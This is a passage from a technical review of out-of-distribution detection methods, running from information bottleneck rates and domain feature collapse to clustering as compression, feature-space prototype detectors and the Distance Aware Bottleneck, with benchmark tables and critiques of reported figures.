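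One model can be used to detect outliers relative to many datasets, including ones it was not trained on. With a model trained on ImageNet, the length statistic separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.856, and the rate of change reached 0.965. The six-statistic version, which used ten network passes per image, averaged 0.850 across twelve pairs with this model and 0.931 with one trained on celebrity faces. With the faces model, it reached only 0.590 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Heng and colleagues also found that inconsistent resizing could make detection look better than it was. AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces was 0.999 when only one of the two datasets had been enlarged, and so blurred, but 0.502 when resizing was matched.

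### Cost and later comparisons

Graham and colleagues' method uses 100 reconstructions, which take 5,050 network passes with a fast sampler. Using 25 reconstructions takes 1,225 passes and lowers AUROC by 0.006 on average, and using 13 takes 637 passes and lowers it by 0.015. The detector in *Beyond Penalization* needs only one pass because it scores an input from a single denoising step.

Javid and colleagues compared the newer detectors on the twelve ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and celebrity faces. They included LMD, which masks parts of an image and fills them in, and EigenScore, which measures the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean image.

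| Detector | Average AUROC | Network passes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| Graham and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |

DUO uses more passes than DiffPath but takes about as long because it can run many of them in parallel. Its AUROC varies widely across the dataset pairs in its average. It was 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but 0.657 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 for CIFAR-100 against faces, where DiffPath reached 0.887.

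Reruns of the same method also give different results. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Graham and colleagues reported 0.979 for their detector, but Javid and colleagues measured 0.944 and Heng and colleagues 0.390. The last figure is close to the 0.402 that Graham and colleagues obtained with squared error alone, which may be a coincidence. On SVHN against faces, Heng and colleagues' main results for the six-statistic DiffPath were 0.964 with the ImageNet model and 0.979 with the faces model, but Javid and colleagues measured 0.328 for DiffPath. Small differences between these averages are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

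## Coding rate inside a classifier

An autoencoder has to reproduce its whole input, and much of its code therefore describes details the user may not care about. A classifier only has to predict a label, so one can train it as a compressor, with a loss that penalizes it for keeping information the label doesn't depend on. Each input then has a rate as well as a prediction, and the rate can serve as an OOD score.

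### The information bottleneck

Let X be the input, Y its label, and Z the representation that an encoder computes from X alone. The information bottleneck objective is

maximize I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z).

The first term rewards what the representation says about the label, and the second penalizes what it says about the input. A larger β means more compression. (Some papers put β on the first term, which reverses its meaning.)

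Tishby and colleagues showed that the labels also determine the distortion measure in the bottleneck problem. The distortion from replacing x with a stand-in x̂ is the KL divergence of p(y|x) from p(y|x̂), the label probabilities given x and x̂. If x is certainly a cat and its stand-in has label probabilities of 90% cat and 10% dog, the distortion is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. Two inputs with the same label probabilities can share a stand-in with zero distortion, however different they look.

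Mutual information is usually too hard to compute for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can optimize. Their method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), has three parts:

- an encoder e(z|x), which turns an input into a Gaussian distribution over representations;
- a decoder q(y|z), which predicts the label from a sample of that distribution;
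- a marginal m(z), which approximates the distribution of representations over all training inputs.

Training minimizes the average of

−log q(y|z) + β KL(e(z|x) ‖ m(z)).

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the rate, as in a VAE, except that a VAE's decoder reconstructs the input instead of predicting a label. The marginal represents the whole training set, so it works like a codebook with a single entry.

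### From a bound to a score

The mutual information I(X; Z) is the average divergence of the encodings from the true marginal p(z). Using m(z) instead gives

average rate = I(X; Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ m(z)).

This follows from splitting log(e/m) into log(e/p) + log(p/m) and averaging each part. The first part averages to the mutual information. The second depends only on z, which follows p over all inputs, so it averages to the divergence of p from m. A divergence is never negative, so the average rate is an upper bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal when m matches p.

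In the example of the clerk who labels pictures with 10% errors, replacing the correct 70/30 marginal with an even one raises the average rate from 0.412 to 0.531 bits. The extra 0.119 bits are the divergence of the 70/30 mix from the even one. The score also no longer distinguishes the rarer animal, because a dog's rate was almost seven times a cat's under the correct marginal, but both are 0.531 bits under the even one.

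The bound applies to the average rate, but a detector uses the rate of a single input. Training keeps the rates of training inputs low, partly by fitting m to their encodings. An unfamiliar input gets a high rate if the encoder places it where few training inputs fall. The objective doesn't enforce this, and an encoder may well encode an image of an airplane close to images of cats. However, the rate, like a likelihood ratio, does not depend on the choice of coordinates for z.

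Alemi and colleagues' experiments on MNIST digits show how much information such a classifier keeps. With 256 latent dimensions and a standard Gaussian as the marginal, its error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came at rates between 10 and 100 bits, although distinguishing ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. When β was large enough to push the information below 3.3 bits, the error rate rose sharply.

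### Unusual inputs and ambiguous ones

Predictive entropy, the entropy of the predicted label probabilities, measures doubt about the label. The rate measures how unusual the code is. Suppose, for illustration, that a clothing classifier gives each image one of a fixed set of codes. The rate is then −log₂ of the share of training images with that code:

| Image | Share with this code | Label probabilities | Rate | Entropy |
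|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handbag | 1 in 8 | 99%, 1% | 3 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Top that could be a shirt or a coat | 1 in 16 | 50%, 50% | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Handbag with a very long handle | 1 in 1,024 | 99%, 1% | 10 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Odd shoe between a sandal and a sneaker | 1 in 1,024 | 50%, 50% | 10 bits | 1 bit |

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, found FashionMNIST test images with a high rate or high entropy, but not both. Some garments had low rates and high entropy, often with the prediction split equally between two classes. The network coded them as normal clothing but could not classify them. One handbag was classified very confidently but had a high rate because of its unusually long handle. The entropy of an ordinary classifier's prediction would not distinguish it from other handbags.

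However, the handbag does come from the FashionMNIST distribution, so flagging it would be a false alarm. Using a version of the model with two latent dimensions, Alemi and colleagues compared the rates of 10,000 normal test images and 10,000 upside-down ones. Only five of the ten highest rates belonged to upside-down images. The other five belonged to two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers, two pictures of unusual coats, and one of a sandal that the network mistook for a sneaker.

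### The 2018 FashionMNIST study

For their main results, Alemi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to encode each garment as a Gaussian over three numbers. The marginal was a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians. Their baseline used the same network without a bottleneck, passing 128 numbers to its last layer. Accuracy was 92.8% with the bottleneck and 92.9% without.

They also tried temperature scaling, which divides the baseline's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With the constant at 100, the probabilities are nearly even for every image. The small differences in entropy that remain depend mostly on how widely the raw outputs vary across classes. The table gives AUROC:

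| OOD images | Baseline entropy | With temperature scaling | VIB entropy | VIB rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| MNIST digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Clothes flipped left to right | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| Clothes flipped upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |

The rate outperformed both unscaled entropies on every test. It clearly outperformed temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, only on digits, where it also reduced FPR95 from 41.9% to 27.3%. Temperature scaling did better on noise and upside-down clothes. The rate had a small lead on clothes flipped left to right, but that lead disappears when the score is the highest temperature-scaled probability, which reached 0.689. Temperature scaling also improved the VIB network's entropy, but the study gives no figures for that comparison.

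The low scores on left-to-right flips are due more to the test than to the detectors, because most garments look much the same in a mirror. The exceptions are the shoes in FashionMNIST, which nearly all point left. If a detector recognized every flipped image in the three shoe classes and guessed on the other seven, its AUROC would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Consistent with this, the rates rose markedly for flipped sandals, sneakers and ankle boots but overlapped heavily with those of the originals for most other classes.

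The ranking reversed for finding misclassified clothes, where the VIB network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.912 and its rate had an AUROC of 0.847. Temperature scaling reduced the AUROC of the baseline's entropy on this task from 0.913 to 0.747. An advantage of VIB is therefore that one network provides a good score for each task. The evidence comes from one small dataset, and Alemi and colleagues called for more experiments.

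### How much to compress

To identify one of ten equally common classes, a code needs ln 10 = 2.3 nats. The rate penalizes these along with everything else. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, separates the two parts:

I(X; Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(X; Z | Y).

The last term is the information about the input that the label doesn't account for. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalizes only this term. It replaces the single marginal with a distribution b(z|y) for each class and penalizes the average of log e(z|x) − log b(z|y). Computing this difference requires the true label, which a new input doesn't have. Fischer therefore also fitted an ordinary marginal, without letting it affect the rest of the training, and scored inputs by their rate under it.

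Fischer's hypothesis was that networks detect OOD inputs poorly partly because they keep too much information about the training data. The test used FashionMNIST again, with four latent numbers and a marginal of 240 Gaussians. The strongly compressed models aimed to keep exactly the 2.3 nats that the label requires. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95:

| OOD images | Ordinary classifier, entropy | VIB rate, weak compression | VIB rate, strong compression | CEB rate, strong compression |
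|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.935, 35.8% | 1.000, 0.0% | 0.571, 80.6% | 1.000, 0.0% |
| MNIST digits | 0.884, 59.0% | 1.000, 0.0% | 0.667, 12.3% | 0.944, 0.1% |
| Upside-down clothes | 0.886, 66.8% | 1.000, 0.0% | 0.527, 17.3% | 0.907, 0.0% |

Some of these figures contradict each other. If a threshold accepts 95% of ID images and rejects 82.7% of upside-down ones, the score correctly ranks at least 0.95 × 0.827 = 79% of pairs of one ID and one upside-down image, so the AUROC cannot be 0.527. The same problem affects the strongly compressed VIB on digits and, to a lesser extent, CEB on both digits and upside-down clothes. The journal version of *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* repeats the figures. By both measures, the strongly compressed VIB failed on noise, but its performance on the other tests is unclear.

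The detection results go against the hypothesis, because the best detector was the VIB model that kept more information than the label requires. Fischer concludes that keeping too little information harms detection but keeping too much may not.

Even at the exact minimum, the rate may not distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from training images. An encoder that keeps only the label maps training images to ten distributions, one per class, and every training image has a rate of 2.3 nats. If the encoder maps a handwritten digit to one of those ten distributions, the digit also has a rate of 2.3 nats. The rate can distinguish the digit from clothes only if the encoder happens to map it to a different distribution.

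Researchers are still refining bottleneck objectives, but they don't always test them on harder tasks. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) reports better detection than earlier bottleneck methods for a digit classifier, with Gaussian noise as the OOD data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a bottleneck term to reshape features instead of scoring inputs by their rate.

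### Discarding the evidence of a shift

A classifier trained only on X-rays doesn't need to represent that an image is an X-ray, since this is true of every training image. But that information would identify a photograph of a house number as out-of-distribution. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this argument as a theorem about training sets from a single domain.

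They assume that an input has two independent parts, class features that determine the label and domain features that don't affect it within the training set. The encoder is deterministic and keeps all the information about the label. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every such representation has the same I(Z; Y), equal to the label's entropy H(Y), so the bottleneck prefers the one with the lowest I(X; Z).
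2. With a deterministic encoder, I(X; Z) is just the entropy of Z.
3. That entropy is the information Z shares with the class features, plus whatever uncertainty about Z remains once the class features are known. The shared information is at least H(Y).
4. A representation that stores only the label reaches H(Y), so at the optimum nothing can remain. The class features then determine Z completely, and Z carries no information about the domain features.

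For example, suppose two diagnoses are equally common, and so are two brightness settings that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Storing the diagnosis takes one bit. Storing both takes two bits and doesn't improve the predictions, so the optimal code drops the brightness.

The theorem doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that single-domain training inevitably leads to poor detection of other domains. Its mutual information describes only how Z varies among training images. An encoder trained on X-rays can ignore differences in their brightness and still map house numbers to a region that contains no X-rays, because the training loss doesn't constrain its output on house numbers. The theorem shows that the training objective doesn't favor preserving evidence of a new domain, but not that the evidence is lost. Real classifiers also don't compress fully, as the rates of 10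 to 100 bits on MNIST suggest. The 2018 study trained a network on FashionMNIST, which is a single-domain dataset, and the rate of its three-number code still detected digits with an AUROC of 0.927.

To cover partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for guessing one variable from another. If half of all images come from another domain and the representation carries only 0.1 bits of information about which domain an image comes from, any detector that uses the representation must misjudge at least about 32% of images. Accurate detection therefore proves that the representation carries domain information, but poor detection doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the detection score may not use it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also that they did not measure the mutual information directly.

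### Testing collapse and filtering by domain

Their benchmark has 11 single-domain datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food, plant leaves and playing cards. From each, they held out a third of the classes as OOD inputs from the same domain, and they repeated the experiment with five random selections. The OOD inputs from other domains were digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

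Their remedy is to check the domain in a separate feature space before using the classifier's features:

1. Pass the image through DINOv2, a vision model trained on a wide variety of images without labels, and measure its distance to nearby training images.
2. Flag the image if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training images' own distances.
3. Otherwise, score the image with an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's features.

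The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50 classifier, averaged over ten of the datasets. Yang and colleagues used OpenOOD's software, which defines the false positive rate as the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Distance to training images, classifier features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
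| Mahalanobis distance, classifier features | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Distance to training images, DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then distance to training images | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Domain filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 60.0% | 11.8% |

DINOv2 features alone separated inputs from other domains almost perfectly but did poorly on new classes. Adding the filter to a detector based on the classifier's features kept most of the strengths of both. The filter did not improve detection of new classes in the same domain, which remained hard for every method.

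The classifier's features kept some domain information, since replacing the highest probability with the Mahalanobis distance more than halved the FPR95 on other domains. On kidney tissue it fell from 76.6% to 3.8%, so most of the error there came from the choice of score. Food photographs are better evidence for collapse, because all six detectors that used the classifier's outputs or features had an FPR95 above 50% on other domains, while the filter followed by the distance to training images reached 2.3%.

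The paper's abstract gives an FPR95 of 53% for a medical classifier on MNIST digits, but this should be 38.2%. In the detailed results for colon tissue, 53.0% is the average over eight OOD datasets. To show that nearby domains are difficult too, Yang and colleagues cite ReAct, which caps unusually strong activations and had an FPR95 of 41.0% on chest X-rays. But using the highest class probability as the detection score gave an FPR95 of 3.3% on the same test.

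DINOv2 brings in knowledge from outside the training set and may have been trained on images much like the OOD ones, so the filter's success doesn't show that collapse caused the original failures. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays to address this, and DINOv2 separated them from colon tissue with an FPR95 of 0.1%. The filter also depends on a clean training set. In the rock dataset, which the averages leave out, outliers such as a marble countertop inflated the distance threshold, and FPR95 on other domains was 52.5% even with the filter. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced FPR95 to 27.9% but flagged more normal images.

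### Rewarding code length instead of penalizing it

Maximal coding rate reduction trains features to require a long code when all classes are coded together but short codes within each class. This spreads the classes apart and keeps each one compact. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this objective doesn't ensure that the features predict the label for the right reason. The result concerns whether predictions stay correct after the data distribution shifts (generalization) rather than out-of-distribution detection.

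They trained a network to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds in images where 95% of the birds had the matching background. On test images with the backgrounds swapped, its accuracy was 46.84%, and only 10.90% for waterbirds on land. Their theory explains how this can happen. If the background agrees with the label in 99% of training images, a code based only on the background has an error rate of 1%. When the relationship reverses, the error rate becomes 99%, but the coding objective stays the same. A code exactly at the optimum can fail completely only if the test data include inputs that could never occur in training, but a code arbitrarily close to the optimum can fail almost completely without such inputs.

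In this example, each background appears in half of the images both before and after the reversal, so the distribution of codes doesn't change. A rate computed from those codes would also have the same distribution, and it could not show that nearly every prediction had become wrong.

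## Distance from stored prototypes

The variational information bottleneck compares every input with one marginal that stands for the whole training set. A detector can instead store a list of typical points, called prototypes, and score an input by its distance from the nearest one. The list is a codebook, and the distance is the error from replacing the input with that nearest prototype.

### Clustering as compression

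Clustering algorithms produce lists of prototypes. The best known, k-means, assigns every training point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats. Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, describe clustering as lossy compression. One records the index of a point's cluster, which takes at most log₂ k bits, instead of the point's exact position. The cluster's center represents the point, and the distance between the two is the distortion.

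Suppose 90% of the training points lie around 0 and 10% around 10. An efficient code uses 0.15 bits for the index of the common cluster and 3.32 bits for the index of the rare one. A new input at −50 is closest to the common cluster, so its index takes only 0.15 bits, but its squared error is 2,500. With this kind of code, no input can have a higher rate than the rarest cluster, so a detector has to rely mostly on distortion.

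K-means ignores the cost of the index. Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, include it by solving a rate-distortion problem with a fixed number of codes:

minimize I(X; X̂) + β × average distortion, over the assignments and the positions of k stand-ins.

Because the positions can move, the solution may be only locally the best. Their algorithm repeats the two Blahut–Arimoto steps and adds a third:

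1. Divide each point x among the centers, giving center h a share proportional to π_h exp(−β d(x, μ_h)), where μ_h is its position and π_h its popularity.
2. Set each π_h to the average share that center h received.
3. Move each μ_h to the mean of all points, weighted by their shares.

As β grows, each point's largest share approaches 1, and the algorithm becomes k-means. The steps work for any distortion measure that is a Bregman divergence, such as squared distance or KL divergence, so codebook entries can also be probability distributions.

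Banerjee and colleagues show that this problem is equivalent to fitting a mixture distribution by maximum likelihood. For squared distance, it is a mixture of round Gaussians, each with variance 1/(2β) in every direction. The equivalence matters for detection because the total cost of a single input is

rate + β × distortion = −ln Σ π_h exp(−β d(x, μ_h)),

which for squared distance is the input's code length under the mixture, up to a constant. A detector that uses this total is therefore a density detector, with the same dependence on coordinates and the same implicit assumption that OOD inputs are spread evenly.

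### Points that need their own code

An outlier can be cheaper to describe individually than as a member of a cluster. Crammer, Talukdar and Pereira (2008), in *A Rate-Distortion One-Class Model and its Applications to Clustering*, build a model on this idea. It has one center, and it codes each of m points either by that center, with distortion d, or as itself, with no distortion. The model minimizes the mutual information between points and codes plus β times the average distortion. It codes point x by the center with probability

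q(0|x) = min{q(0) e^(−βd) / p(x), 1},

where p(x) is the prior probability of the point and q(0) is the overall probability of using the center. If all m points are equally likely, a point belongs fully to the class when

βd ≤ ln(m × q(0)).

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the expected number of points in the class. Naming a point individually takes ln m nats and naming the class takes −ln q(0), so the right-hand side is also the number of nats saved by naming the class. This saving limits how much distortion is acceptable in exchange. If the class holds 90 of 100 points and β is 1, the cutoff is ln 90 ≈ 4.5.

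Raising β shrinks the class. In an example with five points at distortions 1 to 5, the most distant point starts to leave when 1/β falls below 5/ln 5, or about 3.1. Three others follow one at a time, and the class suddenly dissolves when 1/β reaches about 1.5.

Crammer and colleagues tested the model on retrieving news articles about a topic, using KL divergence between word distributions as the distortion. The model roughly matched the better of two earlier methods both when retrieving few articles and when retrieving many. They kept the center learned in training but recomputed class membership over the whole test set, so an article's membership could depend on the other test articles. A detector for single inputs would have to fix the cutoff in advance.

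Toller, Geiger and Kern (2023), in *Cluster Purging*, extend the idea to clusterings from other algorithms. They define the empirical rate-distortion function of a dataset as

R(D) = the minimum of h(c) over all settings of the clustering algorithm whose total distortion is at most D,

where h(c) is the entropy of the cluster indices. Trying every setting is rarely feasible, so they run a few, plot entropy against distortion, and connect the lowest points with straight lines. The slope of a line gives the price, in nats, of reducing distortion by one unit.

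Giving a point its own cluster removes its distortion and raises the entropy by

Δ = [f ln f − (f − 1) ln(f − 1)] / n,

where f is the size of its current cluster and n is the number of points. Cluster Purging flags the point if its distortion is at least Δ divided by the price, for every clustering that it tests. It also flags points that are already alone in a cluster.

For example, suppose a clustering splits 100 points into groups of 90 and 10. A finer clustering splits the group of 10 into 6 and 4, which reduces total distortion by 10 and adds 0.067 nats of entropy, or 0.0067 nats per unit of distortion removed. At that ratio, separating a point from the group of 90, which adds 0.055 nats, is worthwhile if the point's distortion is at least 8.2. For the group of 10, the cutoff is 4.8. A point with a distortion of 6 is therefore an outlier in the small group but not in the large one.

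Toller and colleagues defend this with a political analogy, in which a newcomer with no opinions changes a party of four more than a party of 95. But a large group also gives better evidence of how far its members usually are from the center, and the cutoff formula doesn't directly use that spread.

A user with only one clustering can make a second by moving a single point into its own cluster. Toller and colleagues recommend the most distant point in the largest cluster. By the formula above, the cutoff for that cluster then equals this point's distortion, so the test flags only that point in the cluster, barring ties. Choosing the closest point in the smallest cluster instead flags too many points. On a map of Europe with 100 noise points among 169,673 real ones, it made the cutoffs about 67 times smaller and produced false alarms all over the map.

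They compared detectors on 13 tabular datasets. The table shows average F1 for three ways of clustering the data. CBLOF is an older detector that scales the distance to a cluster's center by the cluster's size.

| Detector | K-means | Hierarchical clustering | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag clusters of one point | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| CBLOF | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Cluster Purging, estimated price | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
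| Cluster Purging, tuned price | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The model from Crammer and colleagues averaged 0.59. All these figures are optimistic because Toller and colleagues chose the settings, including the clustering settings, to maximize F1 on the labeled outliers. CBLOF also received the true number of outliers. Some of the datasets are also poor tests. If half of the points are outliers, flagging every point gives an F1 of 0.67. Heart has close to that share of outliers, and 0.67 is the best F1 that tuned Cluster Purging achieved on it.

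Cluster Purging also looks only for individual outliers. If a hundred similar airplane photographs are mixed in with photographs of cats and dogs, they can form their own cluster and go undetected.

### What feature-space detectors store

Detectors for neural networks usually measure distance between internal features, f(x), because raw pixels are a poor guide to content. Four well-known ones differ mainly in what they keep from training:

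- The Mahalanobis detector stores the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. Its score is the smallest value of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) over the classes.
- The nearest-neighbor detector stores the features of every training input. Its score is the distance from f(x) to the k-th closest of them.
- Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a center e_c and a matrix W_c for each class. Its score is 1 − max_c exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2mσ²)), where m is the length of a center and σ is a chosen width.
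- Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian mixture with one component per class, each with its own covariance. Its score is −ln Σ_c π_c N(f(x); μ_c, Σ_c), where π_c is the share of class c.

The methods need to store the following amounts for d features, C classes and n training inputs. The examples assume 512 features for CIFAR-10, 2,048 for ImageNet, and DUQ centers of the same length as the feature vector.

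| Detector | Numbers stored | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Cd + d(d + 1)/2 | 0.14 million | 4.1 million |
| DDU | C + Cd + Cd(d + 1)/2 | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion |
| DUQ | Cm + Cmd | 2.6 million | 4.2 billion |
| Nearest neighbor | nd | 25.6 million | 2.6 billion |

DDU needs about a twentieth of the memory of the nearest-neighbor detector on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet DDU's thousand covariance matrices take up nearly as much space as the features of all the training images.

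Treating these detectors as codebooks is an interpretation, because none of them minimizes a rate. It does make clear what their scores leave out. The Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor and DUQ scores contain only distortion. DDU includes a rate of sorts, because if one class dominates the sum, its score is, up to a constant,

−ln π_c + ½ × squared Mahalanobis distance under Σ_c + ½ ln det Σ_c.

The first term is the code length of the class index, and the last one favors tightly packed classes.

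The choice of covariance can reverse the ranking of two inputs. For example, suppose a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one class, and mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in another, equally common class. The shared variance is 5, so an input at 4 has a Mahalanobis score of 16/5 = 3.2 and an input at 15 has a score of 5, which makes the input at 15 look more unfamiliar. DDU reverses the order, giving them 4.7 and 4.1 nats respectively, because the input at 4 is far outside the narrow class and two standard deviations from the mean of the wide one.

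The extra detail in DDU doesn't always help. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared it with DUQ and an unmodified network:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

The figures are AUROC, averaged over three training runs. DDU's poor result on near OOD inputs for ImageNet may be partly due to its covariances. Each ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, too few to determine a full covariance matrix over 2,048 features without further assumptions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also cite a warning from Postels and colleagues that such methods are sensitive to the choice of architecture and training.

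### Vector-quantized autoencoders

A vector-quantized autoencoder has an actual codebook, which it learns together with the network. Its encoder turns an input into M vectors, the quantizer replaces each with the nearest code vector, and the decoder rebuilds the input from those code vectors. The quantization error,

(1/M) Σ ‖z_j − e_k(j)‖²,

is the average squared distance between each encoder output z_j and its code vector e_k(j). It measures distortion inside the network, so a detector can compute it without running the decoder.

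The indices of the chosen code vectors also form a sequence, and a second network can learn to predict each index from the ones before it. The average negative log probability this network assigns to the indices, called the autoregressive loss, measures the rate as the code length per index. An input can have a low quantization error and a high autoregressive loss, much as a random string of English letters has familiar letters but is very unlike English text.

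Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, tested both scores on current and voltage recordings from arc welding. The network learned to judge weld quality on overlap joints, where one metal sheet lies on another, and then received 104,531 recordings from T-joints. They evaluated detectors with a measure of their own, which simplifies to

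1 − F_OOD / (1.5 × F_ID),

where F_ID and F_OOD are the quality classifier's F1 on familiar and unfamiliar data. Autoregressive loss scored 0.35, reconstruction error 0.28, quantization error 0.20 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.05. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder generalized well enough to reproduce the new joints, which kept its errors low.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, and they are not AUROC values. A classifier that does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar data gets 0.33 by this formula, so even the best score reflects almost no difference in performance. A score of 0.20 means that F1 was about 20% higher on the unfamiliar data. A classifier scores higher on this measure if it fails on unfamiliar welds, whereas AUROC would directly measure how well a detector separates familiar welds from unfamiliar ones.

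Hahn and colleagues also used the autoregressive loss to decide when to retrain the classifier as welding conditions changed. This led to retraining at 17 of 53 stages, and after an early dip in performance the classifier did about as well as one retrained at every stage. They did not compare this with retraining at 17 arbitrary stages, so some of the reduction in retraining may have been possible without a detector.

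### When an unfamiliar input lands next to a prototype

A small distance from a prototype doesn't guarantee that training inputs lie nearby. Suppose the features of one class form a ring of radius 3, and the prototype is the class mean. The prototype is then at the center of the ring, where there are no training inputs. An OOD input that lands there is at distance 0 from the prototype, while every training input is at distance 3. A nearest-neighbor detector would catch it, because the closest stored point is 3 away. Several prototypes spread around the ring would work too.

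Learned codebooks can have a similar problem, called codebook collapse, in which the quantizer assigns nearly all inputs to a few code vectors and leaves the rest unused. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, attribute this to a mismatch between where the features lie and where the code vectors lie. They drew features at random from one disk and code vectors from another. As they moved the disks together, the share of code vectors in use rose from 2% to 100%, and the quantization error fell from 1.19 to 0.05. When the disks had the same center but the code vectors' disk was larger, usage fell to as little as 45%, while the error rose only to 0.08.

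Fang and colleagues study image reconstruction, but the case of the larger disk also suggests a problem for detection. The unused code vectors lie outside the training features, so an OOD input can land next to one and get a very low quantization error. A detector could still identify such an input by its rate, because an index that never occurred in training should have a very long code. A detector that uses only quantization error could avoid the problem by deleting unused codes after training.

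No choice of prototypes helps if the encoder has removed the difference between out-of-distribution and training inputs. This happens in feature collapse, where the network maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same features. If an airplane gets exactly the same features as a training image of a cat, its distance to the nearest prototype is zero even when the detector stores every training input. Classifiers are prone to feature collapse because their training rewards ignoring differences that don't affect the label.

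DUQ counters feature collapse with a gradient penalty that keeps the network's output sensitive to changes in the input. DDU uses spectral normalization, as does SNGP, which puts a Gaussian process on top of the network. Spectral normalization limits the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This limit alone doesn't prevent collapse, since a network that gives every input the same features also satisfies it.

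The protection comes from combining the limit with residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x). If g can stretch distances by at most a factor c, then

(1 − c) ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (y + g(y))‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − y‖.

With c = 0.5, two inputs keep at least half of their distance in each block. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since ten such blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. If c is 1 or more, the lower limit disappears. Hofman and colleagues set the bound on the singular values to 6 in their version of SNGP, so the inequality does not protect that network against collapse.

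Preserving distances also conflicts with classification. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in most of their pixels if the cat has moved, and a useful classifier should bring them together. Spectral normalization limits how much the network can shrink distances, whether between these two photographs or between photographs of a cat and an airplane.

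## A codebook of distributions and the Distance Aware Bottleneck

The Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB) learns a small codebook of Gaussian distributions together with the classifier, whereas most of the prototypes described so far are points. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, built DAB on the variational information bottleneck (VIB), whose encoder turns each input into a Gaussian over representations. DAB compares each encoding with the codebook instead of VIB's single marginal, and its OOD score is the encoding's expected KL divergence from the codebook.

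### Compressing a cloud of Gaussians

For an input x, the encoder outputs a Gaussian p(z|x) with mean μ(x) and covariance Σ(x). Training on CIFAR-10 produces 50,000 Gaussians, one per image. DAB compresses them by replacing each with one of k codes, which are themselves Gaussians, q₁ to q_k. The distortion is the KL divergence of the encoding from the code that replaces it, KL(p(z|x)‖q_κ), where κ is the index of the code. The rate is the information that the choice of code carries about the input.

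VIB compresses inputs into encodings, and the divergence of an encoding from the marginal is the rate. DAB compresses those encodings again into a codebook, and in this second compression the same divergence counts as distortion.

In one dimension, the divergence of an encoding N(μ, s²) from a code N(m, v) is

½ [ (μ − m)²/v + s²/v − 1 + ln(v/s²) ] nats.

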